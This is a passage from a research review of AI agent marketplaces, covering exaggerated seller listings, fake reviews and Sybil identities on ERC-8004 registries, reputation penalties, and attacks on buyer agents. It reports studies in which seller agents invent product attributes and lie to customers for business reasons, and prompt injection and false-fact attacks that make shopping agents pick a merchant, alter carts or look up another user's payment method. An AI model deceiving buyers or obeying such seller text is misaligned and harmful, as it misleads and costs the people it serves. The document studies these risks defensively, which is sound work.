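odds that the tool works, given the claim = odds before reading × *a*/*b*,

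where *a* is the chance that a seller with a working tool makes the claim and *b* is the chance that a seller without one does. When *a* equals *b*, the claim tells the buyer nothing. A moderate rise in claims can leave *a* well above *b*, which is why buyers did fine under four of the models.

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it. When every seller wants to be chosen regardless of what its product can do, theory predicts that they will all make whatever claims sell. The result resembles what George Akerlof called a market for lemons in 1970, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so good quality earns nothing extra. The history of the contact database shows that exaggeration was profitable in this market too, but only one of the five models exaggerated to that extent. No market rule stopped the other four from doing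 the same, so their buyers were relying on the sellers' restraint.

### What the buyers could not see

Tang and colleagues told buyers that all the tools cost the same, and hid vendor names and usage counts, so that only the descriptions could change the buyers' choices. Buyers also had no memory of earlier questions, whereas a real buyer agent that kept records could drop a seller after a few empty answers. The collapse on Amazon therefore shows what can happen when descriptions are the buyer's only evidence, but it is a poor forecast for markets where buyers know more. Real markets would also mix sellers running on different models, which the study did not test.

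Usage counts alone might not have helped buyers much. The tools that could answer almost nothing were chosen between 867 and 1,926 times in each Gemini market, and a buyer could have mistaken those totals for a sign of quality.

Seller ratings and memory of past purchases seem to help protect buyers. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers, some of which were identities of a single operator that advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyer agents could see seller ratings and their own last ten purchases. When three of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, they took less than 5 per cent of revenue, and when nine were, they took 10 to 17 per cent. But buyers were protected partly because they bought less, as bids fell from about ten per round to six.

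*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which seller agents decide whether to cheat. An honest sale of a good product earned the seller $4, while passing off a poor product as a good one earned $6 and cost the buyer $4. With ratings as the only safeguard, GPT-4o sellers made an average of 45.8 false sales per run, about one sale in eight. The researchers then let sellers attach a bond, money that a seller forfeits if a buyer's challenge shows the listing to be false. False sales fell to 14.0 per run, and total sales rose by more than a quarter. The bond worked less well when messages about a price war pressured sellers. The simulation also assumed that a challenge always reveals the truth.

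So far, public registries show little sign of the convergence seen in the Gemini markets. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examines 400 servers drawn at random from the official registry of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. Among the 195 that ran, no tool description closely matched another author's. The comparison relied on shared words, so it would miss the same claim worded differently, and most of the tools were not direct rivals. Afsar also cites a study by Bharti in which descriptions changed on only 8.6 per cent of servers over 89 days. The seller agents in Tang and colleagues' markets rewrote their descriptions in at least 77 per cent of their turns.

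### Does asking for honesty help?

In a shorter rerun on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools return. Contradicted claims fell from 3.9 per listing to 0.8, and buyer success rose from 41 to 94 per cent. When the researchers instead told the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected, contradicted claims rose to 5.4 and buyer success fell to 30 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers behaved much the same under all three instructions.

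The same kind of instruction had much less effect in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Merchant agents wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues while competing with rivals that sold nearly identical goods. Although they were instructed to be honest, 63 to 80 per cent of the attributes they added under competitive pressure had no basis in the product's record. Rewording the instruction six ways did not reliably fix this. The models were older than those in Tang and colleagues' study, and the merchants knew only some of their product's true attributes, so they had gaps to fill with invention. Buyer agents chose the padded listing over an honest one at least 80 per cent of the time. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose a penalty driven by customer complaints.

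How often seller agents commit fraud also depends on the objective they are given. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found that, in simulated markets for expert services, the agents' fraud rates tended towards either zero or 100 per cent, while human sellers' rates fell in between. Fraud was often near 100 per cent when the agents were told to serve their own interests or had no stated objective.

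Training models to increase sales can also make them more deceptive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win simulated sales and found that a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A model that avoids deception today could become deceptive if a vendor keeps training it to increase sales.

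Some false claims may be careless rather than deliberate, though they harm buyers just as much. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending-machine businesses, with no instructions about how to behave. It classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, mostly because of false statements of fact. The available summaries of the agents' reasoning confirmed an intent to mislead in only 15 per cent of the flagged cases, and in none of those involving false statements of fact. Such summaries can miss intent, but the agents also rarely checked a fact just before stating it, which is consistent with carelessness.

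### Testing models before they sell

Tang and colleagues propose testing models as sellers before anyone deploys them in that role. The tester would give a model accurate information about a product and a reason to overstate it, say nothing about honesty, and count the claims that the information contradicts. This looks practical because a short test could have caught the problem. In every market where buyer success collapsed, contradicted claims had passed the highest level seen under the other models within three rewrites.

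*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for customer-service agents. The test first checks that a model knows what a customer is owed, then gives it a business reason to deny the claim. Across 18 models, the rate of lying ranged from zero to 54 per cent. In a second version, the models were told to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in about 87 per cent of cases with that instruction, up from 9 to 16 per cent without it, while GPT-5.5 didn't lie in either version. A model that passes a test without an instruction to lie may therefore still lie for a vendor that asks it to, so a useful test of seller agents would include both conditions.

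Such tests would mainly help honest vendors avoid models that exaggerate on their behalf and help developers correct the behaviour before release. They would protect buyers less against a vendor that wants to exaggerate, because that vendor can choose a model that failed the test or write the false listing by hand. A buyer agent normally can't tell which model, if any, wrote the text.

### Tests run by the registry

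A registry could instead test the tools and publish the results next to each description. Buyers would then have evidence that doesn't depend on the seller's honesty, and sellers of good tools would have a reason to agree to testing, since a missing result would look suspicious. Tang and colleagues recommend this for platforms that run the tools themselves and can record which fields each one returns. Coinbase's x402 facilitator handles only the payment, so the Bazaar would have to buy test calls.

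The calls can be cheap. The 600 runs in Tang and colleagues' study cost $8.94, about 45 cents per tool. At that rate, testing all of the roughly 23,000 resources in the Bazaar would cost about $10,000, although some services charge far more per call. Labour may be the larger expense, since the researchers wrote each tool's inputs by hand. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a way to automate this step, in which an agent calls each tool with realistic inputs, retries if its own input caused an error, and records a pass or a fail.

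Buyers could learn something just by testing whether a server starts. Afsar tried once to start each of the 400 randomly chosen servers without login credentials, and only 48.8 per cent started. Another 13.3 per cent needed credentials, and most of the rest failed to start.

It is easier to test whether a service returns an answer than whether the answer is correct. Tang and colleagues checked that each tool had found the right product or account and that the value was of a plausible kind, such as a whole number for a follower count, so an invented number would have passed. To catch made-up weather data, a registry would need to compare the answers with a trusted source or with several independent services.

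Test results also go out of date. *ProbeID* (2026), a study of how to recognise tools by their behaviour, warns that a tool's behaviour can change even if its version number stays the same, so a registry would need to repeat its tests and date the results. It would also need to disguise its test calls as ordinary purchases, or a dishonest seller could give good answers only to the registry.

No one has yet measured how much published test results would improve buyer agents' choices. The closest evidence is an exploratory experiment by Wang, in which adding star ratings led five models to choose the listing with more sales language less often, by 13 to 42 percentage points. Buyer agents therefore seem to consider information from outside the seller's text when a registry shows it to them.

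## Can identity records and ratings separate honest sellers from false ones?

If a registry publishes no test results, a buyer agent can still look up a seller's identity record and ratings. The identity record shows who holds a particular cryptographic key. Ratings can show how the seller has treated its customers, but only if they come from real, independent customers.

### What an identity record proves

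The owner of an ERC-8004 identity token proves control of it by signing with the private key of the blockchain address that holds the token. Changing the address that receives an agent's payments requires a signature from the new address. These rules stop an outsider from taking over a known seller's record, but a fraudulent seller can satisfy them as easily as an honest one because both hold their own keys.

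A new key costs nothing to create. Sun and colleagues observe that binding an identity to a key does not limit the influence someone gains from having more identities. One operator can pose as several competing sellers or as a crowd of satisfied customers, and can return under a new name after a fraud. Posing as several sellers works even in a market without ratings.

### Several sellers with one owner

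Li and colleagues tested this with the same imitation of Bazaar search, categories, queries and models as in their experiment on crafted listings. They added one, three or five fake sellers to each category, gave each seller its own web domain and realistic details, and recorded 1,620 decisions. The models picked a fake seller in 27.5 per cent of valid decisions with one fake seller per category, about 49 per cent with three and 60.2 per cent with five.

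A simple model comes close to these figures. Suppose the shortlist holds *k* honest services that appeal to the model as much as each fake one does, and the model chooses evenly among them. Then *n* fake sellers together win a share of

*n* / (*n* + *k*).

The result for one fake seller implies that *k* is about 2.6. The formula then predicts 53 per cent for three fake sellers and 65 per cent for five, slightly more than the experiment found. The extra identities therefore seem to have worked mainly by making up more of the options, which takes no skill in writing listings.

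The formula also suggests why crowded categories resist fake sellers better. More good honest rivals make *k* larger and can push some fake sellers off the ten-place shortlist. Averaged over the three models, five fake sellers won 16 per cent of decisions in the crowded cryptocurrency category, 77 per cent in weather and 93 per cent in document generation. However, a category that resists one fake seller may still be vulnerable to several. In compliance services, a single fake seller was never chosen, but five won 41 per cent of decisions.

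Extra listings, like crafted text, cost almost nothing beyond hosting and domain names. But the researchers' search program used a trust score only to break ties. On the real Bazaar, past payments affect ranking, so an attacker would also have to fake some customers. Limiting the number of listings per domain would not have stopped these fake sellers, since each had its own domain, and it could hurt honest firms with many services. In a registry snapshot from April 2026, one domain accounted for 77.5 per cent of 13,760 listings.

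### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

The other use for extra identities is to create fake customers, and the best evidence on this comes from the ERC-8004 registries. Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback record up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, three blockchains that host the standard. The table gives their main results. The figure for 1,000 reviews is their median cost per review multiplied by 1,000.

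| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Cost of 1,000 reviews | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
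| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after cleaning | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no registration file. The paper's abstract says that 3 to 15 per cent of agents have a "live" service endpoint, but the detailed analysis counts agents whose file declares a service, so the share with a working service may be lower. Reserving a name before launching a service is legitimate, but a buyer agent that treats registration as a sign of an operating business will usually be wrong.

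Ratings don't reliably identify real services either. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file, so they offered nothing a customer could find.

The scores also mean different things, because reviewers use the same numerical field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Tags are supposed to separate these, but on Ethereum even scores tagged "review" include both ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100. The standard's designers left the field open so that developers could record whatever they needed. An agent that averages the scores without sorting them gets a number with no clear meaning.

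Agents rated on two blockchains offer a rough test of whether ratings measure quality. If they do, an agent that scores well on one chain should tend to score well on the other. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation was 0.05, or practically none. Among 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14, which is also too weak to distinguish from chance.

### What it costs to change a rating

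The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contract accepts scores far outside any normal scale, so one extreme score can move any average to any level. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Capping scores at 100 prevents this but leaves a slower method. To raise an average *m* over *n* ratings to a target *T*, an attacker needs

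*n* × (*T* − *m*) / (100 − *T*)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 reaches 90 with one more. For the median agent on each chain, one perfect rating was enough to reach 90, so the median cost of the manipulation equals the cost of one review. The same $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain or $0.055 on Ethereum can also destroy a good reputation when scores have no cap.

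The amounts at stake are also small. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, 259 times the median cost of changing a score. The study did not examine whether any buyer lost money because of a false rating.

A thousand false reviews on Base would cost about $2.70, roughly a quarter of the price of the 10 USDC data-cleaning job. One address could post them all, because the registry lets an address review the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base did so 1,181 times. An attacker who wants the reviews to look independent also has to create and fund separate addresses, which adds some transfer fees.

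According to the standard, unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and its summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers to include. Other systems are expected to emerge that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these systems did not yet exist, so a buyer agent facing unknown reviewers has little basis for choosing among them.

### Reviewers who share a funder

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's address first got its money. A new address needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and someone has to send it. When several reviewers' money traced back to the same source, the researchers flagged them as a possible coordinated group.

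Addresses funded from the same source may still have different owners. A cryptocurrency exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one address, and a platform may fund new users' addresses to get them started. The study excluded smart contracts as funders, but this removes only some of these innocent cases. The flagged shares are therefore better read as estimates of suspicious reviewing than as counts of fraud.

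In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour leaves little doubt that they were coordinated. On Base, a single operator funded 80 addresses through a contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions after that. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, and nearly three quarters of the reviews had a score of exactly 70.

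Much of this activity does not look like an attempt to promote particular sellers. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged reviews, the median score on Ethereum fell by 11 points among agents that still had other reviews, as would be expected if the flagged reviews had inflated it. But the median change was a rise of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and close to zero on Base. Automated programs may have posted many of the scores for reasons unrelated to any sale. Whatever the motive, the effect on a buyer agent is much the same, because 86.8 per cent of rated agents on Base had only flagged reviews.

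### Tying reviews to payments

A registry could accept reviews only from addresses that have paid the seller. ERC-8004 makes proof of payment optional, and between 98.7 and 100 per cent of feedback on the three chains included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent anyone a USDC transfer of the type x402 uses.

A smaller check by Sun and colleagues in October 2026 found the same gap. Among the first 10,000 identities on Ethereum, they found 980 feedback records, 645 of them from one reviewer. They could retrieve and read the attached files for 219 records. Two of these files contained a structured payment reference, and none contained a task identifier in the expected fields. Both payments had reached the seller's declared address, although one file named the wrong blockchain. Neither file identified what the seller had delivered,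 so even these two records don't show that the buyer got what it paid for.

The registry does not check the links itself. In a local test, Sun and colleagues submitted one consistent record and seven with missing or contradictory links, and the registry accepted all eight. A separate program that compared each record with the payment and the task accepted only the consistent one.

Such a check would exclude reviewers who never paid, but not a seller who makes wash payments, buying its own service through an address it secretly controls. If a registry required a one-cent purchase for every review, a thousand false reviews would require $10 in purchases, all of which would return to the seller. The payments could fit within Coinbase's free monthly allowance, so the total cost on Base would stay close to $2.70, plus the cost of moving money between addresses.

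Xiong and colleagues' data suggest that proof of payment is weak evidence of independence. On Base, 770 reviews declared a payment, and the funding test flagged 92.6 per cent of them, the same rate as among reviews with no evidence. Of the 770, 669 pointed to an actual transfer, nearly always through the escrow contract of one marketplace. If that marketplace funds its users' addresses, this might account for some of the flags.

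### Ranking sellers by who pays them

Counting payments has the same weakness as counting reviews, since a seller can create both. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose weighting each payment by the reputation of the payer. Their method, TraceRank, gives each address a starting score based on outside evidence such as its trading record or social media activity. An address with no such evidence starts at zero. A service's score is then

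*R* = *s* + *α* × (*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …),

where *s* is its own starting score, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are its payers' scores, and *α* is a constant between 0 and 1. The weights *w* are each payer's share of the payments received and add up to one. In working out these shares, a payment counts as the logarithm of one plus its dollar value, and it counts for less as it ages.

Shi and Joo illustrate this with two services. A spam service promises free tokens and receives one dollar from each of 10,000 new wallets. A background-check service receives $5,000 in total from 50 experienced traders. The spam service ranks higher by number of payments and by total value. Under TraceRank, the spam service scores zero because all its payers score zero. The background-check service receives some of the traders' reputation.

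This formula therefore makes wash payments from new wallets useless, but it has other weaknesses. The expression in brackets is an average, so the number of reputable payers makes no difference. One one-cent payment from an address that scores 0.8 gives a new service the same score as a thousand payments from such addresses. A dishonest seller needs only one reputable wallet of its own, or one reputable customer who tries the service once.

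Averaging also lets an attacker harm a rival. If each of the 50 traders paid $100, an attacker could send the background-check service about $330 in one-dollar payments from new wallets. These would make up half of the service's weighted payments and halve the score it gets from its payers. The rival would keep the money but drop in the ranking. Shi and Joo report no experiments, and the method depends heavily on starting scores that someone else has to supply and protect from manipulation.

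Another approach calculates separate ratings for each buyer. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) rates a service by following payment paths from services and buyers that the buyer already has reason to trust. One of its three methods treats these paths like pipes and measures the maximum flow from the buyer to the service. Fake buyers can pay one another as much as they like, but the flow into their group cannot exceed the capacity of its links with everyone else. To create such links, they would presumably have to pay services that real buyers use, and they would not get that money back.

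Ramji and colleagues used 157 days of payment records, covering 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million on 16 blockchains. They simulated attackers trying to change the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers have used. This is the strongest evidence so far that payment records can resist wash payments, though the attacks were only simulated.

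The protection may still be weak for a buyer with a short history. At the same rate, changing the ratings seen by an agent that has spent $20 would cost $4, less than one 10 USDC job. An honest newcomer is also at a disadvantage if its customers have no connection to the buyer, because no path leads from the buyer to the newcomer.

### Making influence cost money

A registry can also weight reviewers by stake, the money they deposit. Sun and colleagues give the example of Kleros, a system for settling online disputes that selects jurors in proportion to their stake. Splitting a deposit among 100 identities doesn't change someone's total chance of selection. If a review registry worked this way, a thousand identities would have no more influence than one with the same total deposit.

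Stake limits the value of extra identities but does not make reviewers honest. An attacker can withdraw the deposit afterwards unless someone proves that the reviews were false, and a wealthy attacker can deposit more. Genuine customers may not bother to deposit anything, since a buyer agent that has paid one cent for a weather reading has little reason to lock up money to review it.

Xiong and colleagues recommend setting a fixed scale for each tag, replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean, and requiring evidence of a real interaction. They also recommend limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder, and making influence cost more as the value at stake rises. Together, these changes would stop the cheapest attacks. The researchers have not built or tested the combination, and attackers could respond by funding their addresses from separate sources.

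### A penalty based on complaints

A platform that cannot check sellers' claims may still receive complaints. The difficulty is that some satisfied customers complain by mistake, while some cheated customers never notice. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty) for this situation. It takes the form

*P* = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

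where *P* is the amount subtracted from the seller's reputation, *r* is its current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of sales that led to complaints. The platform chooses *c*, the overall severity. Reputation recovers gradually between penalties.

The threshold *τ* protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. If the penalty were proportional to all complaints, a seller that never lied would still keep losing reputation. Yang and colleagues therefore set *τ* a little above the complaint rate for honest sellers, which the platform can estimate from the sellers with the fewest complaints. If 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain and the platform sets *τ* at 1.5 times that rate, *τ* is 0.075, the value in the study.

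The factor 1 + *λr* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints. To keep the expected penalty for a lie roughly constant, each complaint above the threshold must count for more. If *p*₀ is the chance that a misled buyer complains about a seller with zero reputation, and *p*₁ is the chance for a seller with a perfect one, then the penalty has to be *p*₀/*p*₁ times as severe at the top. Setting 1 + *λ* equal to that ratio gives

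*λ* = *p*₀/*p*₁ − 1.

The study sets *λ* = 3.6, which makes misled buyers 4.6 times less likely to complain about a seller with a perfect reputation. The researchers based this value on assumptions about trust, not on measurements of real buyers.

If 20 per cent of a seller's sales lead to complaints, the excess over the threshold is 0.125. The penalty is then *c* × 1.72 × 0.125, or 0.215*c*, for a seller with a reputation of 0.2, and *c* × 4.24 × 0.125, or 0.53*c*, for a seller with a reputation of 0.9. At a complaint rate of 5 per cent, the penalty is zero for both.

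In simulated markets with 30 merchant agents, buyers did better under CARP than under no penalty or any of five other rules, with all four language models tested. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91 per cent under a constant penalty, 89 per cent under CARP without the threshold, and 96 per cent under each of three established methods for tracking complaints.

### Getting merchant agents to respond

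These results also depend on SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction), a short note that appears in the merchant's instructions after its reputation has fallen. It states that the merchant's last change hurt its sales and that the merchant should reverse it. Yang and colleagues added the note because the merchants invented most of the attributes they added despite instructions to be honest, and the penalty alone barely changed this. The models did not connect their falling sales with their false claims.

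When the note stayed in place after reputation recovered, the share of invented attributes fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A general reminder to review past work, given at the same moments, had almost no effect. When the note disappeared as soon as reputation recovered, merchants went back to inventing attributes until the next penalty.

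SPARC helps a vendor whose agent exaggerates against the vendor's wishes. A vendor that wants to deceive can choose not to use SPARC, and the platform then has to rely on CARP to reduce that vendor's sales. Yang and colleagues gave vendors SPARC in all their comparisons of penalty rules, so those comparisons don't show how well CARP would protect buyers from uncooperative vendors.

The complaints were also simulated. No merchant could abandon a damaged reputation and register again, and no rivals filed false complaints. Both would be easy in a market where identities are cheap. Suppose an honest seller has sold 1,000 lookups at one cent each, and 5 per cent of buyers have complained. A rival could raise the complaint rate to 20 per cent for $1.88 by buying 188 more lookups and complaining about every one.

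CARP also needs buyers to notice when something is wrong. A buyer agent that receives invented weather data may never find out, and so never complain. Yang and colleagues found that their method breaks down when complaints from misled buyers become nearly as rare as mistaken ones. Complaints may be that rare for many small data purchases.

### A good record followed by one fraud

Even accurate ratings describe only past behaviour. A seller can earn them honestly and then cheat when a large enough payment comes along. Such a fraud pays if

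*g* > *q* × (*V* − *N* + *b*),

where *g* is what the seller gains by cheating, *q* is the chance that the fraud becomes known, *V* is the future profit it expects from its good record, *N* is what it could earn by starting again under a new identity, and *b* is any bond it would forfeit. Suppose the 10 USDC job would cost the seller $6 to do properly, and the chance of exposure is one half. The seller then stays honest only if exposure would cost it at least $12. Free identities and cheap reviews raise *N*, because they make it easier to start again, and so make fraud more attractive.

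A seller can build a good record through small sales, then use it to steal a larger sum. For example, a seller could provide 1,000 good weather lookups for a cent each, then take 10 USDC for the data-cleaning job and deliver nothing. Under the Beta reputation method, one of the established rules in Yang and colleagues' comparison, a long clean history dilutes recent complaints. The usual form of the method would still give this seller a score of 99.8 per cent.

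CARP would not penalise the seller either, if all these sales fell in the same period. If 5 per cent of the lookup buyers complain by mistake, one more complaint brings the overall rate to 5.1 per cent, below the threshold of 7.5 per cent. Weighting complaints by the amount paid, instead of counting them, would expose the fraud, because the stolen job accounts for half of the seller's revenue. But an attacker could then give a false complaint more weight by making a large purchase.

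ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so a fraudster can buy one that already has good ratings instead of building a record. The blockchain records the transfer, so a careful buyer agent could ignore reviews from before it. That precaution would fail if the original owner handed over the private key instead, because the registry would show no change.

The Bazaar's ranking signals can be up to six hours old, so a trusted seller can cheat many buyers before the signals reflect it, and later penalties don't return those buyers' money.

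A buyer can limit such losses by using a seller's record to decide how much to risk, as well as whether to buy. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a general reputation score puts no upper limit on what a buyer can lose. It proposes capping payments according to the trust that honest agents have extended, so that adding identities to a dishonest group cannot raise the group's limit. An agent following this approach might pay a new seller a cent for a lookup but refuse to send it 10 USDC in advance. Honest newcomers would therefore have to wait longer for larger jobs.

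## What can a seller's messages make a buyer agent do, and what limits the damage?

Every buyer sees the same listing, but a seller in contact with a buyer agent can write text for that one sale. In the 10 USDC data-cleaning job, the two sides may exchange several messages about the price and the deadline. Even in the one-cent weather lookup, the agent reads the seller's reply, which states the price and can include free text, and then the weather data. As with listings, the language model reads all of this alongside the user's instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart.

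### Persuasion, false credentials, anchoring and injection

A seller's message can influence the agent in four main ways:

- Persuasion is sales talk that makes an offer look better without telling the agent to do anything. It may be true, as when a seller reports that nine in ten customers stay instead of reporting that one in ten leaves.
- A false credential is an invented certificate, award or past customer. Someone could check it, but the agent usually doesn't.
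- Price anchoring is the use of an opening offer to pull the final price towards it.
- Prompt injection gives the agent an instruction, for example to ignore rival sellers or to pay a different address.

Different kinds of seller messages call for different defences. A filter that looks for commands will miss sales talk, and a fact-checker will miss a message that misleads without a false statement. In their study of rival vending-machine businesses, Li and colleagues call this last kind "manipulation". Their examples are artificial urgency and unfair terms presented as generous. They reserve "deception" for demonstrably false claims.

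Persuasion can be worth a lot of money to a seller. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models two matched products, added a sales sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences each won at least 95 per cent of choices and so looked equally strong, but the price premium that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. With the strongest sentence, a data-cleaning seller could charge 12.14 USDC while an identical rival charged 10 and still win half the sales. This is only a rough guide, because the products were headphones and coffee machines and most of the models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

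### Microsoft's simulated market

The best-known experiment on manipulation between agents is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which came mainly from Microsoft. In its market, assistant agents bought for synthetic customers, and service agents sold for synthetic businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive order proposals and pay for one.

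Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The benefit of a purchase was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what the order was worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. An assistant that chose an unsuitable business therefore lost its customer the whole price.

To test manipulation, the researchers changed what some businesses wrote about themselves. They compared honest descriptions with five tactics: fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, a simple injected instruction to choose the business, and a stronger injection posing as an emergency warning about the business's competitors.

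Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. They often sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it injected instructions, and the psychological tactics also won it extra payments. Another small model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases to reveal much about its resistance.

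A seller could exploit all the models without writing anything misleading, by responding first. The models accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions, so resisting a seller's text doesn't ensure that a model compares offers. A buyer's software could hold proposals until a deadline and then show them to the model together, but the study didn't test this.

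When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 65 per cent with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these tests on current models, so the ranking of models is out of date. The closest newer evidence comes from attacks on AP2, the protocol in which users sign mandates for their agents' purchases.

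### Commands and false facts

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. Without an attack, the agent ranked suitable products first in all ten trials. When a merchant's product description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that merchant's product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the result clearly contradicted the user's request. Every mandate remained cryptographically valid. The test covered only one task and one model.

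In a larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found that a false statement of fact can work where a command fails. They ran three attacks on the unmodified AP2 reference software with the Gemini Flash-Lite models that its sample agents use. An instruction to look up another user's payment method succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, and an instruction to alter the cart succeeded in 56 per cent. The third attack used a false claim about the cheaper product instead of an instruction, for example that the maker had discontinued it and that a more expensive one had replaced it. The agent recommended the more expensive product in 73 per cent of trials.

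The table shows how often several models accepted the false claim.

| Model | Recommended the dearer product (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2 |

All 17 Google models in the study fell between 23 and 73 per cent, and the more capable ones were no safer. Claude Opus 5 treated the claim as something to verify. It checked availability with the merchant, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Training can therefore make a model resistant, but a buyer can't tell from a model's price or maker whether it is.

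Models can reject commands more easily than false facts because they can learn to distrust any order in a product description, while a false statement about stock looks like information a shopper needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed injected instructions in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on false facts in 9 of 32, though the two sets of scenarios differed. Over three rounds of rewording, the success rate rose from 32 to 90 per cent for the payment-method attack and from 14 to 56 per cent for the cart attack.

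How the text reaches an agent also affects whether the agent follows it. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim pasted into the chat in all eight trials, but followed the same claim in all 12 trials when it fetched the claim from a web page. Agents get most of a seller's text by fetching it, so protection that works only on pasted text does little to help them.

Some sales also go through on false claims. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for second-hand goods with 100 agents, running on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini or DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers then had each of five models run 20 of the agents. Under ordinary instructions, 15 per cent of these agents' agreed sales were completed even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. When the agents were told to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33 per cent on average and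 56 per cent for GPT-5.4. The agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from items they had never held.

### Bargaining over the price

A seller's opening offer can raise the price a buyer pays even if it contains no false statement. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that final prices were generally higher when seller agents opened with a higher price. Buyers paid less on average when they made the first offer, so a buyer agent can save money by going first. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found a weaker effect from sellers' opening offers, which influenced the final terms but did not determine them.

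The agent can lose that gain by revealing too much. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), if the agent discloses the most its user would accept, the simulated counterparty always offers exactly that and doesn't change its offer. If a firm would pay up to 14 USDC for the cleaned file and its agent says so, a seller following this rule charges 14, even if it would have accepted 10. The rule is part of the benchmark's design, not a finding about real sellers, but a self-interested seller would behave this way. An agent can't reveal a limit it has never seen, which is one reason to keep the final limit in the wallet and give the model only a lower target.

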